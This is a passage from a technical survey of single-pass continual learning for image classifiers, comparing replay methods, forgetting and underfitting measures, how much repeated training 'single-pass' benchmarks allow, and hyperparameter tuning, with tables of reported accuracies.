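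DER++ leads ER in every row, but its lead becomes very small after a single epoch, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where 0.4 points could easily be noise. The ranking of ER and a third method, FDR, does change. FDR stores the network's outputs at the end of each task and penalises later departures from them. On Tiny ImageNet, it is slightly ahead of ER after 100 epochs with all three buffers. After one epoch, it stays near 5% while ER climbs to 16% as the buffer grows, since stored outputs are of little use when the network that produced them had not learned the task.

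Buzzega and colleagues accept showing each example only once, and their digit benchmark, MNIST-360, does so. Batches contain two digits at a time, the images rotate gradually, and nothing marks a change of task. Joint training reaches 83.0% and a network with no protection against forgetting reaches 19.1%, which leaves plenty of room to compare methods. ER's accuracy rises from 49.3% to 75.2% as its buffer grows. They recommended making tests realistic by removing task boundaries and limiting memory, and not relying on the single-epoch rule for datasets that a network cannot learn in one epoch.

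### A single pass with no change of task

Joint training for one epoch shows how much a network underfits, but it can't show whether a stream learner could avoid underfitting. *One Pass ImageNet* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied that question by training a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet in random order, with no division into tasks. The network reached 76.9% accuracy after the usual 90 epochs, but only 30.6% after one pass with the same training settings.

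They then added a replay buffer, and for every incoming batch of 128 images the network also trained on one, three, five or eight batches from the buffer. The amount of training can be measured in epoch equivalents, the number of examples processed in gradient updates, including repeats, divided by the number of examples in the stream. Eight replayed batches for each new one give nine epoch equivalents. The last column shows networks that had the same amount of training but could access the whole dataset.

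| Epoch equivalents | Buffer of 1% | Buffer of 5% | Buffer of 10% | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.7 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| 4 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| 6 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| 9 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 68.2 |

The best one-pass run recovers 34.4 of the 46.3 points that separate naive one-pass training from 90 epochs. Of the remaining 11.9 points, 8.7 come from training for nine epochs instead of 90, and 3.2 from storing only a tenth of the images. Buffer size hardly matters at two epoch equivalents, where a network that can revisit only 1% of the images scores within 1.4 points of one that can revisit them all. At nine epoch equivalents, the same restriction lowers the score by 8.9 points. Too little training is the main problem at first, and variety in the replayed images becomes important later.

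The choice of images to replay mattered less. Hu and colleagues favoured images with a high loss, which gave 65.0%, compared with 64.7% for drawing images uniformly. They also expected some forgetting of early images even in a random stream. With a 10% buffer, that forgetting and the limited variety of the replayed images together lowered the score by no more than 3.2 points.

### An i.i.d. reference and linear probes

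ImageNet in random order has no sequence of tasks, so it cannot show how forgetting and underfitting combine. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning* (Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods on class-incremental streams and included an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) reference. The reference uses the same procedure as experience replay (ER), including the buffer and the number of updates, but receives the stream in random order. The difference between ER's score and the reference's score shows how much the score drops when classes arrive task by task.

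Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, tuned each method on the first four tasks, and ran five random seeds. New images arrived in batches of ten, and most methods added ten images from a buffer of 2,000 and made three updates per incoming batch.

Besides final accuracy, they reported probed accuracy, which uses a linear probe to measure how well a network's features separate the classes. The researcher freezes the network, replaces its output layer with a new one, and trains only that layer on all the training data seen so far. The probe trains on data the learner no longer has, so probed accuracy is not a score the learner could have reached on the stream. High probed accuracy with low final accuracy means that the features still separate the classes but the network's own output layer does not use them well.

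| Method | Final accuracy | Probed accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. reference | 35.3 | 45.8 | |
| ER | 28.2 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| ER + LwF | 30.4 | 44.4 | 15.3 |
| DER++ | 29.3 | 44.0 | 13.4 |
| MIR | 29.4 | 43.4 | 11.6 |
| ER-ACE | 29.9 | 42.4 | 14.9 |
| RAR | 28.2 | 42.3 | 14.9 |
| SCR | 28.3 | 37.0 | 20.3 |
| GDumb | 18.5 | | |
| A-GEM | 3.1 | 18.7 | 2.9 |

MIR makes a trial update on new data and replays the stored examples whose loss rises most. RAR alters replayed images to bring them close to the boundary between classes. SCR trains the features to group images of the same class, then assigns each test image to the class with the nearest mean. GDumb uses the stream only to fill its buffer and trains a network on the buffer alone.

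ER finishes 7.1 points below the i.i.d. reference, but its probed accuracy is only 0.9 points lower, so almost all the damage from learning the classes in sequence is in the output layer. A probe also improves the reference by 10.5 points. Because the reference's data never changed, that part of the shortfall comes from underfitting in its output layer.

Near-equal probed accuracy means that the sequence did little harm beyond what one short pass had already done, but the features may still be poor. Prabhu and colleagues got 28.6% on CIFAR-100 from untrained random features, so a probed accuracy of 45% is modest for a trained network.

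The accuracy lost to sequential training also depends on buffer size. ER ends 12.6 points below its i.i.d. reference with 500 stored images but only 4.1 below with 8,000, while the gap in probed accuracy stays under two points. Another test with 8,000 images suggests underfitting. When ER replayed 118 images per update instead of ten, its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 43.0%, above the reference's 39.0%. The reference still replayed only ten, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sequence, which would require giving both the same amount of training.

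### Whether old tasks get worse or better

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also questioned the usual forgetting measure, because it counts as forgetting the accuracy that an old task loses merely because the number of classes grows. They instead used cumulative accuracy, $b_k^t$, which is the share of test images from tasks 1 to $k$ that the model at time $t$ classifies correctly when it may choose only among the classes of those tasks. Cumulative forgetting is the drop in $b_k^t$ over time, averaged over $k$.

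Suppose a model gets 60% of the first task's images right just after learning that task's five classes. At the end of the stream, it must choose among 100 classes and gets 30% of those images right, so ordinary forgetting is 30 points. If it chooses only among the first five classes, it gets 65% right. It has become better at telling those classes apart, and cumulative forgetting is −5 points.

This is roughly what they observed. Ordinary forgetting was high and grew along the stream, while cumulative forgetting showed some improvement on old tasks for nearly every method. SCR, which learned quickly at the start, stayed about level. They attribute the improvement to the network making too few updates on a task to learn it fully, so later training can easily improve it. Replay supports this explanation because it keeps training the network on the old classes. However, the published formula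 subtracts the current accuracy from the best accuracy up to and including the current model, so the result can never be negative. The improvement must therefore come from a comparison with earlier models only.

Forgetting still happened during the stream. Worst-case accuracy combines accuracy on the current task with the lowest accuracy each earlier task has had since the model learned it. For ER it is 12.5%, less than half the final accuracy. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then recovered, so testing only at the end of training does not reveal the drop. The damage to A-GEM was permanent, since even a probe on its features reaches only 18.7%. A-GEM does not train on its stored examples, so it gets no further training on old tasks.

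*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) reports a similar split between features and output layer after long training. It defines shallow forgetting as a loss of accuracy in the network's own output, and deep forgetting as a loss of accuracy in a linear probe. On three image datasets, small replay buffers prevented most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting took much larger buffers, and the gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Networks that started from pre-trained weights showed almost no deep forgetting.

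They propose a cause other than underfitting. After long training, the network classifies every stored example correctly, but many different class boundaries would do that. With few stored examples, the boundary that training finds often puts some of the other old images on the wrong side. A weak output layer can therefore come from too few updates, as in one pass, or from fitting the stored examples too closely, as after many epochs.

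Their theory also describes a way that long training can damage features. For old classes that the network does not replay, what remains of the class averages is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With typical values of 0.1 and 0.0005 and batches of 128, training on 5,000 images would leave about 82% of this remainder after 100 epochs and 99.8% after one. The result assumes that the network has already fitted its current data, which is not true in the first epoch.

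### Splitting the score into learning and retention

A probe needs the old training data, but the accuracy matrix alone also gives some information. Wang, Michel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning*, use learning accuracy, the mean accuracy on each task just after the model learns it, together with a measure they call relative forgetting. For each task, relative forgetting is the share of the best accuracy that the model has lost by the end. The two give an approximate lower bound on average accuracy:

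$$A_T \gtrsim \text{learning accuracy} \times (1 - \text{relative forgetting}).$$

An example with two learners on five tasks shows why a relative measure is needed. One learner starts at 30% accuracy on the first task and ends at 10% on every task, and the other is half as accurate at every point. Ordinary forgetting is 12.5 points for the stronger learner and 6.25 for the weaker one, but relative forgetting is 42% for both.

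Separating forgetting from too little training shows large differences between methods with similar single-pass scores on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images. The last row adds the paper's own training scheme, described below.

| Method | Average accuracy | Learning accuracy | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 31.9 | 51.5 | 39.1 |
| DER++ | 32.3 | 55.3 | 41.3 |
| ER-ACE | 34.2 | 40.0 | 17.7 |
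| OCM | 35.7 | 42.0 | 17.9 |
| ER with collaborative learning | 44.5 | 70.9 | 37.7 |

ER and DER++ learn new tasks better than ER-ACE and OCM, but they lose about 40% of what they learn, compared with about 18% for the other two. The average accuracies of all four methods are within four points of each other. Buffer size mostly affects retention. When ER's buffer grows from 1,000 to 5,000 images, relative forgetting falls from 55.7% to 23.1%, while learning accuracy stays between 50% and 54%. A single-pass benchmark can therefore still measure forgetting if researchers report more than the final score.

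In the collaborative scheme, two networks learn from the same stream and from each other's outputs on images with different amounts of distortion. The scheme raised ER's learning accuracy by 19 points and its average accuracy by 12.6, while relative forgetting barely changed. This is good evidence that slow learning was limiting ER's accuracy. However, some of the gain comes from the extra computation of training two networks on several versions of each image, and from combining the two networks' answers. Wang, Michel and colleagues note that repeated updates on each batch do not close the gap to multi-epoch learning and can increase forgetting.

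Their figures are also evidence against treating joint training for one epoch as an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, ER reached 62.3% in a single pass, while joint training reached 56.7% in the test by Buzzega and colleagues. The settings differ, but the main reason is probably that joint training without a buffer uses each image once, while ER keeps training on stored ones. The i.i.d. reference from Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues avoids this problem because it also uses replay.

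Learning accuracy is also an imperfect measure of underfitting. On Tiny ImageNet with 10,000 stored images, ER-ACE had a learning accuracy of 4.9% and a final accuracy of 25.9%, so it got much better at its tasks after they had ended. ER-ACE trains new classes only against others in the same batch, so at first the network tends to predict old classes instead of new ones, and replay corrects this later. A low score right after a task may therefore come from this bias toward old classes even if the network has learned useful features.

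### Ignorance and myopia

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia* that two problems can matter more than forgetting in single-pass learning. They use "ignorance" for the failure to learn enough useful features in one pass, and "myopia" for the tendency to learn features that serve only the current task.

To study ignorance, Wang, Geng and colleagues merged all classes into one stream in which any class could appear at any time. On CIFAR-100, a network trained from random weights stayed below 10% accuracy. Replay, contrastive learning (training that pulls images of the same class together) and distillation raised it to about 20%, and a network pre-trained on ImageNet did far better. The score below 10% probably overstates the problem, because the network that Prabhu and colleagues trained for one epoch on randomly ordered CIFAR-100 reached 33.0%. Wang, Geng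 and colleagues use vision transformers in their main experiments, and these usually learn poorly from small datasets without pre-training. If the merged stream used them too, the architecture may explain much of the gap between the two scores.

When plain training got enough extra updates on each batch to take as long as the more elaborate methods, it performed about as well as they did on CIFAR-10. Much of those methods' gain in a stream without task changes therefore seems to come from additional training.

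To study myopia, Wang, Geng and colleagues trained a pre-trained network on CIFAR-10 task by task, with no replay, and followed its confusion matrix, which shows how often the network takes each class for another. The score for cars started at 0.95 and fell to almost zero during the fifth task, when the network began to label cars as trucks. They argue that forgetting should be gradual, so such a sudden collapse must have another cause. A network that has only had to tell cars from aeroplanes can rely on wheels. When trucks arrive, wheels no longer help, and the network confuses the two classes because it never learned the difference, rather than because it forgot it.

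The wheels example is plausible, but suddenness is weak evidence for it. Training on trucks alone raises the "truck" output for anything that resembles a truck, and this can happen within a few steps. The paper's own results also fit this explanation, since a class-mean classifier applied to the same features was less biased towards the new classes than the network's output layer.

They looked for a more direct sign of myopia in the output weights. For the weights $w$ of one class, they compute

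$$s(w) = \frac{\text{mean of } |w_j|}{\text{maximum of } |w_j|}.$$

Four equal weights give $s = 1$, and four weights with only one nonzero give $s = 0.25$. For old classes, $s$ fell as new tasks arrived, so the decision came to depend on fewer features. The drop in $s$ accompanied the collapse, but this does not prove that it caused the collapse.

Their remedy, tested on pre-trained networks, has three parts: a penalty on sparse output weights, a term that pushes the features of different classes apart, and replay aimed at pairs of classes that the network confuses. In one ablation on CIFAR-100, the learner stored 500 images and could use them only once every 100 updates. The scores are averages of accuracies measured during training.

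| Training | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| ER | 61.3 |
| ER with the sparsity penalty | 64.5 |
| ER with the sparsity penalty and class separation | 66.1 |
| Targeted replay alone | 71.9 |
| All three | 74.1 |

The two terms that act on the structure of the classifier and the features add 4.8 points, and targeted replay alone adds 10.6. Directly comparing easily confused classes evidently helps more than a broader set of features. The full method's advantage also depends on how scarce replay is. On CIFAR-10, when the learner could use 500 stored images every ten updates, ER and EWC both scored 91.2%, and the full method scored 90.7%.

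Wang, Geng and colleagues support their account with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. They treat the model after task $t$ as a draw from a distribution $Q_t$ over possible weights. If the loss never exceeds $K$, then for any fixed $\lambda > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lambda K^2}{m_t} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,Q_{t-1}) + \frac{T\log(T/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

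Here $R$ is the expected loss summed over the tasks, $\hat{R}$ is the same sum on the training data, and $m_t$ is the number of examples of task $t$ that the learner has time to process. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,Q_{t-1})$ measures how much the model's distribution changes during task $t$. With ten tasks, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the best choice of $\lambda$ would leave a penalty of about 0.065 per task if the learner processes 5,000 examples of each, and about 0.21 if it processes 500, even if the distribution never changed.

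Extra epochs add no new examples, so they do not increase $m_t$. They can lower the training loss $\hat{R}$, but they usually also move the model further from the previous one, which increases the divergence. The bound thus contains a version of the trade-off between learning a task well and staying close to the previous model.

The inequality does not bound forgetting, however. $R$ sums each task's loss measured right after the model trains on that task, so a model could satisfy the inequality and then forget everything. Wang, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this sum does not describe performance across all tasks together. They interpret both forgetting and myopia as aspects of the divergence term, but the theorem does not separate the two.

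### Forgetting within a single pass

Too little training does not explain every low single-pass score. In the no-replay experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting*, more data per task lowered final accuracy. On Split CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell from 44.4% with 1,500 images per task to 39.5% with 5,000, and backward transfer fell from −18.0 to −25.3. On permuted digits, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 57.9%. If too little training had been the main problem, more images should have helped.

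If backward transfer is defined in the usual way, the accounting identity from the first section puts accuracy just after learning at about 59% with 1,500 CIFAR-100 images per task and 61% with 5,000. For the digits, it was 70% and 71%. The model learned new tasks about as well with less data, so the decline came from forgetting. These scores are too high for a class-incremental test without replay, which suggests that the network had to choose only among the classes of one task, an easier setting than the streams above.

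The paper's theory also implies that training for a single pass does not prevent forgetting. It measures forgetting as the increase in squared distance between the weights and an old task's best weights. The result applies to strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. As the data per task grow, the part of the forgetting bound that comes from differences between tasks approaches twice the average squared distance between the earlier tasks' best weights and the last task's. With enough data, a single pass moves the model as far from its old solutions as many epochs would.

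Li and Hiratani (2026), in *Implicit Target Shift in Online Learning*, found a way to describe underfitting and interference in the same units. They studied kernel regression, which includes linear regression as a special case, and proved that learning from examples one at a time gives the same model as offline regression on altered targets. A new example alters the effective targets of earlier ones. If the model's prediction for the new input $x_{n+1}$ is off by $e$, the effective target of an earlier example $x_i$ changes by

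$$-\eta\, e\, k(x_{n+1}, x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k$ measures the similarity of the two inputs. Large errors on similar inputs do the most damage.

In the two-weight regression from the theory section, the first example has a target of 1, but one step of size 0.5 moves the prediction only halfway, so the effective target is 0.5. The missing 0.5 is underfitting. The second example has an error of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.6 to the first, so its interference changes the first example's effective target by $-0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.09$. The result, 0.41, equals the model's final prediction for the first example. With training to convergence, underfitting would be zero and interference would be 0.36.

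Li and Hiratani also derived corrected targets that lead a one-pass learner to the offline solution, but computing them exactly requires knowing all future examples. An approximate version uses only past data. In tests with neural networks on domain-incremental Split CIFAR-10 and CORe50, training on these approximate targets beat training on the true labels, although the theory does not strictly apply to such networks.

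### Which comparison isolates which cause

A learner that sees each example only once needs sample efficiency, which Buzzega and colleagues called a confounding factor. Li and colleagues object that a 50-epoch test hides it. A one-pass test on a hard dataset, however, hides differences in retention. DER++ retains far more than ER on CIFAR-10 with a small buffer after 50 epochs, yet little of that difference appears in single-pass scores.

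Neither protocol is neutral, but a researcher can separate the causes by changing one condition at a time.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, one epoch or many | Too little training | 56.7% or 92.2% on CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues |
| Same updates and buffer, classes in sequence or in random order | Cost of the task sequence | 28.2% or 35.3% on CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues |
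| Same number of updates, small buffer or whole dataset | Cost of limited storage | 65.0% or 68.2% on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues |
| Same features, the network's own output layer or a linear probe | Weakness of the output layer | 28.2% or 44.9% on CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues |

The accuracy lost by training on tasks in sequence still includes both what the model forgets and what it never learned because it did not see certain classes together, such as cars and trucks. Cumulative accuracy removes the effect of the growing number of classes, but it doesn't separate these two causes. To separate them, *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks designed to retain everything it has learned, and measures the quality of its features with linear probes. Since the ensemble cannot forget, any remaining shortfall that slow learning does not explain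 comes from never having trained on the tasks together.

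## How much repetition a "single-pass" benchmark still allows

Benchmarks labeled "single-pass" differ widely in how much training they permit, though the comparisons so far treat one pass as a single condition. On CIFAR-100, the learners tested by Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues made three updates on every incoming batch, while the original experience replay (ER) learner made one. In either benchmark, a network can train dozens of times on a stored image that appears only once in the stream.

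### What "one pass" can mean

Mai and colleagues use the loosest definition of a single pass, in which the stream delivers each batch only once but the learner may reuse the examples in its buffer any number of times. They call a method "online-able" if it does not need to revisit examples it has already processed, which rules out iCaRL's way of choosing images to store.

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) also limits updates. Its definition of an online learner allows only one update per example, unless the example is in memory. The ER algorithm that Chaudhry and colleagues tested follows this rule because it makes one update per batch. Three updates per incoming batch would break the rule, unless the current batch counts as part of the memory.

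*Class Incremental Online Streaming Learning* (Banerjee, Verma and colleagues, 2021) sets the strictest conditions. Examples arrive one at a time, the learner may not loop over any part of the dataset, and it must be ready for testing at any moment. The score is the learner's accuracy divided by that of a model with unlimited access to the data, averaged over all the tests. On CIFAR-10 with the classes in sequence, A-GEM scored 0.34, the same as a network with no protection against forgetting. The paper's own method, CIOSL, scored 0.90.

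CIOSL nevertheless repeats a lot of data. Its buffer holds the features of 1,000 past examples. With each new example, it replays 16 stored ones for classification and another 16 for distillation, so it processes 33 examples for every one that arrives. Its feature extractor was pre-trained on ImageNet and then frozen, and one of the four test streams consists of 100 ImageNet classes, so the extractor has already learned from a dataset containing those classes before the stream begins.

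RanDumb, the random-feature method from Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, avoids all of this repetition because it stores no examples and processes each image once. But most methods in single-pass comparisons use a buffer, so readers can't tell how much a method trains from the "single-pass" label alone.

### Counting the repeats

Epoch equivalents make these set-ups comparable. If each incoming batch has $b$ new images, and the learner makes $K$ updates on it with $m$ replayed images in each update, then

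$$\text{epoch equivalents} = \frac{K\,(b+m)}{b}.$$

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used ten new and ten replayed images per update. On CIFAR-100, whose 50,000 training images make 5,000 incoming batches, they made three updates per batch. That gives 15,000 updates of 20 images each, or 300,000 processed images, equivalent to 6 epochs. On the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet, they made nine updates per batch, which gives 90,000 updates and 1.8 million processed images, equivalent to 18 epochs. These figures are calculated from the published settings and include the 5% of the stream held out for validation. Excluding it would shorten the stream and the training equally, so the epoch equivalents would stay the same.

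The count differs between methods even within that study. SCR, which groups images of the same class, needs large batches, so it replayed 118 images per update instead of ten.

| Set-up | New images | Replayed per update | Updates per batch | Epoch equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER, Chaudhry and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| ER, CIFAR-100, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
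| ER, Tiny ImageNet, same study | 10 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| SCR, CIFAR-100, same study | 10 | 118 | 3 | 38.4 |
| SCR, Tiny ImageNet, same study | 10 | 118 | 9 | 115.2 |

The ImageNet test by Hu and colleagues showed that these differences are large enough to affect scores. On CIFAR-100 with 8,000 stored images, SCR's lead over ER disappeared once ER used the same replay batch.

Images are also used very unevenly around the average of 6 updates per image. If the learner fills a buffer of 2,000 images by reservoir sampling, about 8,400 of the 50,000 images are expected to enter it (roughly $2{,}000\,(1+\ln 25)$). The other 83% contribute to three updates each and are then discarded. Images that enter the buffer contribute to about 21 updates on average. An image that is in the buffer when it first fills up and stays until the end is replayed about 72 times after that point. A short multi-epoch run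 with the same total number of image uses would use every image equally.

### Repeated augmented rehearsal

Making more updates on each incoming batch is an obvious remedy for too little training. Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues (2022), in *Repeated Augmented Rehearsal*, studied when it helps. In plain repeated replay, the learner receives a batch $B_t$ and makes $K$ updates on it. For each update $k$ it draws a new batch $B^M_{t,k}$ from the buffer and takes a step on both:

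$$\theta_{t,k+1} = \theta_{t,k} - \eta\,\nabla L(B_t) - \eta\,\nabla L(B^M_{t,k}),$$

where $L$ is the mean loss on a batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The network may fit the few stored images and do badly on the rest of the old data. Chaudhry and colleagues had shown that mixing in new data can limit this overfitting. They took a network with 85% accuracy on a first task of digit images and kept training it on ten stored images from that task, one per digit, which lowered its accuracy on the task to 40%. Adding images from a second task with slightly rotated digits prevented the overfitting. When the second task conflicted with the first, as when an upside-down 2 looks like a 5, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with the stored images alone.

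Repeated updates weaken the protection that new data gives against overfitting the buffer. The incoming batch stays the same through all $K$ updates, while the replayed batch changes each time, so the network fits the incoming batch much faster. Zhang and colleagues found that after about five updates, the loss on the incoming batch was 10 to 100 times lower than the loss on the replayed images. By then the incoming batch's gradient is very small, so the remaining updates amount to training on the buffer alone. After two Mini-ImageNet tasks with ten updates per batch, the network had a loss of 2.1 on the stored images of the first task and 7.9 on its test images.

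The risk also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues proved that with reservoir sampling and one update per batch, ER gives each old stored image a weight of $\beta\lambda$ relative to a new image, where

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{images in the current task}}{\text{images in the buffer}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1 + 2N_{\text{cur}}/N_{\text{past}}}.$$

$N_{\text{cur}}$ counts the images seen so far in the current task and $N_{\text{past}}$ those in all earlier tasks. With 20 CIFAR-100 tasks of 2,500 images and a buffer of 2,000, $\lambda$ is 1.25, and the weight rises from 0.42 at the end of the second task to 1.13 at the end of the twentieth. The pressure to fit the buffer therefore grows as more tasks arrive, and is greater when tasks are large compared with the buffer.

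The proposed remedy, repeated augmented rehearsal (RAR), randomly alters every image in both batches before each update, for instance by rotating it or changing its contrast. The incoming batch looks different every time, so its loss stays close to that of the replayed images and it remains a check. The altered stored images also cover more of the variety in the old data. With ten updates per incoming batch and equal numbers of new and replayed images, RAR performs 20 epoch equivalents of training.

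The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. The ordinary version of each method makes one update per batch, and the RAR version makes ten. ASER, another replay method, chooses images that help preserve the boundaries between classes.

| Method | 2,000 stored, ordinary | 2,000 stored, RAR | 5,000 stored, ordinary | 5,000 stored, RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 19.0 | 27.8 | 26.2 | 36.2 |
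| MIR | 18.4 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 36.1 |
| ASER | 20.9 | 28.1 | 24.3 | 35.8 |
| SCR | 32.0 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| DER | 8.4 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 41.9 |

Across four benchmarks, RAR raised ER's accuracy by 9 to 17 points. It also changed the ranking of methods: with 5,000 stored images, DER scored 17 points below ER in the ordinary version and almost 6 points above it with RAR. DER probably did worse in the ordinary version because it relies on stored outputs from an undertrained network, the same problem that lowered FDR's scores in the one-epoch tests. Either method can therefore score higher on a single-pass benchmark, depending on the number of updates per batch and the use of augmentation.

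The gains depend on augmentation as well as extra computation. Without augmentation, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet fell quickly when the learner made more than two updates per batch. With only one update per batch, augmentation lowered accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, presumably because altered images are harder to learn and the network was already undertrained. When augmentation was combined with more updates, accuracy levelled off at around ten updates per batch and did not noticeably drop even at 20.

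Repetition without augmentation helped only on CLRS, a set of satellite photographs where $\lambda$ was 1.12. That is close to the 1.25 for CIFAR-100, so $\lambda$ alone cannot explain why repetition helped on CLRS but not on CIFAR-100. Sequence length may explain it, since CLRS had five tasks and CIFAR-100 had 20, and $\beta$ rises as earlier tasks accumulate.

### GDumb: one look at the stream, many at the buffer

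GDumb, which earlier comparisons used as a baseline, only fills a buffer of $k$ images while the stream runs. It divides the space equally among the classes seen so far and accepts a new image if its class is below that share. If the buffer is full, it first deletes a random image from the largest class. When predictions are needed, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer. GDumb receives no information about task boundaries, and Prabhu, Torr and Dokania used the same training settings in all their main experiments.

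On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for MIR and 41.3% for ER. Five updates per batch raised MIR to only 49.3% and ER to 42.4%. GDumb also beat several methods designed for multi-epoch training on sequences that start with 50 classes and then add one at a time. But on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, it ended at 24.1% with 2,000 stored images, while iCaRL, which trained on the full data of each task, ended at 42.9%.

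In supplementary experiments with a smaller network, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania varied the number of passes over the buffer. Their results on CIFAR-10 with 500 stored images follow.

| Passes over the buffer | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.4 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 46.4 | 47.5 |

GDumb's longest run processes 500 images 512 times each, or 256,000 image presentations in total. The stream in this test had 48,750 images, so the run amounts to about 5.3 epoch equivalents, slightly less than ER with three updates per batch. All of this repetition falls on the 1% of images in the final buffer, and the other 99% are never used for training. To give predictions after each of the five tasks, GDumb must train five times, which comes to about 26 epoch equivalents.

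GDumb satisfies its creators' definition of online learning because it trains only on images in memory. *FETCH* (2024), which introduces a related method with compressed storage, also classifies it as online. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues disagree because they think an online learner should be able to make predictions after every training step, and GDumb must retrain first. They include it only as a baseline. Banerjee and colleagues list GDumb as an online method but mark it as breaking the streaming rules because it goes over stored examples many times before each test.

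Retraining can be faster than online learning. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that GDumb trained in 60 seconds, while A-GEM and GEM, which both count as online methods, took 449 and 5,238 seconds. GEM uses each new example once but solves an optimisation problem at every update. However, GDumb's 60 seconds of training produce only one up-to-date model. A learner that had to make predictions after every batch would need to repeat that training for each of thousands of batches, and in a real stream new data would keep arriving in the meantime.

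Whether repeated training on a small balanced sample beats stream learning can depend on the data. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, GDumb, which trains this way, scored 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with classes in sequence, while the stream learner CIOSL scored 0.90. They did not count GDumb as the best method, because it retrains. On video frames of objects, shown in their original order one class at a time, GDumb scored 0.79 and CIOSL 0.96.

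### Tuning as hidden access

Researchers also use task data to choose settings such as the learning rate, usually by running the whole task sequence for every candidate value. De Lange and colleagues warn that tuning on validation data from all tasks can give overoptimistic results that a true continual learner could not reproduce.

The A-GEM protocol avoids the problem by tuning on three separate tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues then reset the network, so only the chosen settings carry over to the scored tasks.

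Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues followed a similar plan but tuned on the first four tasks of the 20-task stream, with 200 trials per method. On CIFAR-100, each trial processes 60,000 images (10,000 images at 6 epoch equivalents). All 200 trials process 12 million, equal to 240 epoch equivalents of the full stream, while the run that produces the score uses 6. The trials affect the final model only through a few chosen settings, so they matter far less than 240 epochs of training would, but they do help a method start its single pass with a well-chosen learning rate.

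Tuning on a short sequence can also favour the wrong settings. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that their trials always favoured a large replay batch after four tasks, because the buffer still held a large share of the data seen so far and training mostly on it worked well. They therefore fixed the replay batch at ten images for every method except SCR. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with RAR. Tuning on a few separate tasks led to many updates and weak augmentation, which suit short sequences but overfit the buffer on long ones. The tuned version scored 23.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.8% for their preset values, but did slightly better on CORe50.

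Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the settings during the stream. Their learner monitors its accuracy on the replayed images and changes the number of updates and the strength of augmentation to keep that accuracy near a target such as 90%. Accuracy above the target suggests that the network has started to memorise the buffer. This version reached 29.6% on CIFAR-100 and beat the preset values on all four benchmarks, without a separate tuning run. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (2024) gives another reason to adjust settings during training. In its tests on sequences of one-epoch tasks, the learning rate was always the most important setting, but the importance of the others changed from task to task.

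It is less clear how much tuning inflates published scores. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* examines class-incremental methods that train for many epochs. Its protocol has two phases with the same number of tasks and classes but different data, such as two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The first phase tries 30 random combinations of settings, each on five class orders, and the second phase applies the best combination to the new classes. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their reported performance, and the problem was worst for the most recent ones. Many earlier studies had chosen their settings on the same test data they used for the reported scores.

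*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) reports a more reassuring result. It compares tuning on the full sequence with four more realistic approaches, including tuning on the first task only, for five replay methods (among them ER, iCaRL and DER++) on four datasets, again with multi-epoch training. No approach was consistently better than the others. With 20 candidate settings and ten tasks, tuning on the first task also requires only about 30 rounds of training on a task, compared with more than 200 for tuning on the full sequence.

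The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Lee and colleagues took the first task from the same dataset as the later ones, so settings that suited it were likely to suit the rest. The two-phase protocol applies the settings to new classes and includes complicated methods with many settings. Together, the studies suggest that access to the later tasks gives little advantage on standard benchmarks, but that careful tuning to one dataset can make a method look better than it would on another. Neither study tested single-pass training, where results for RAR and replay batch size show that the choice of tuning tasks can matter a great deal.

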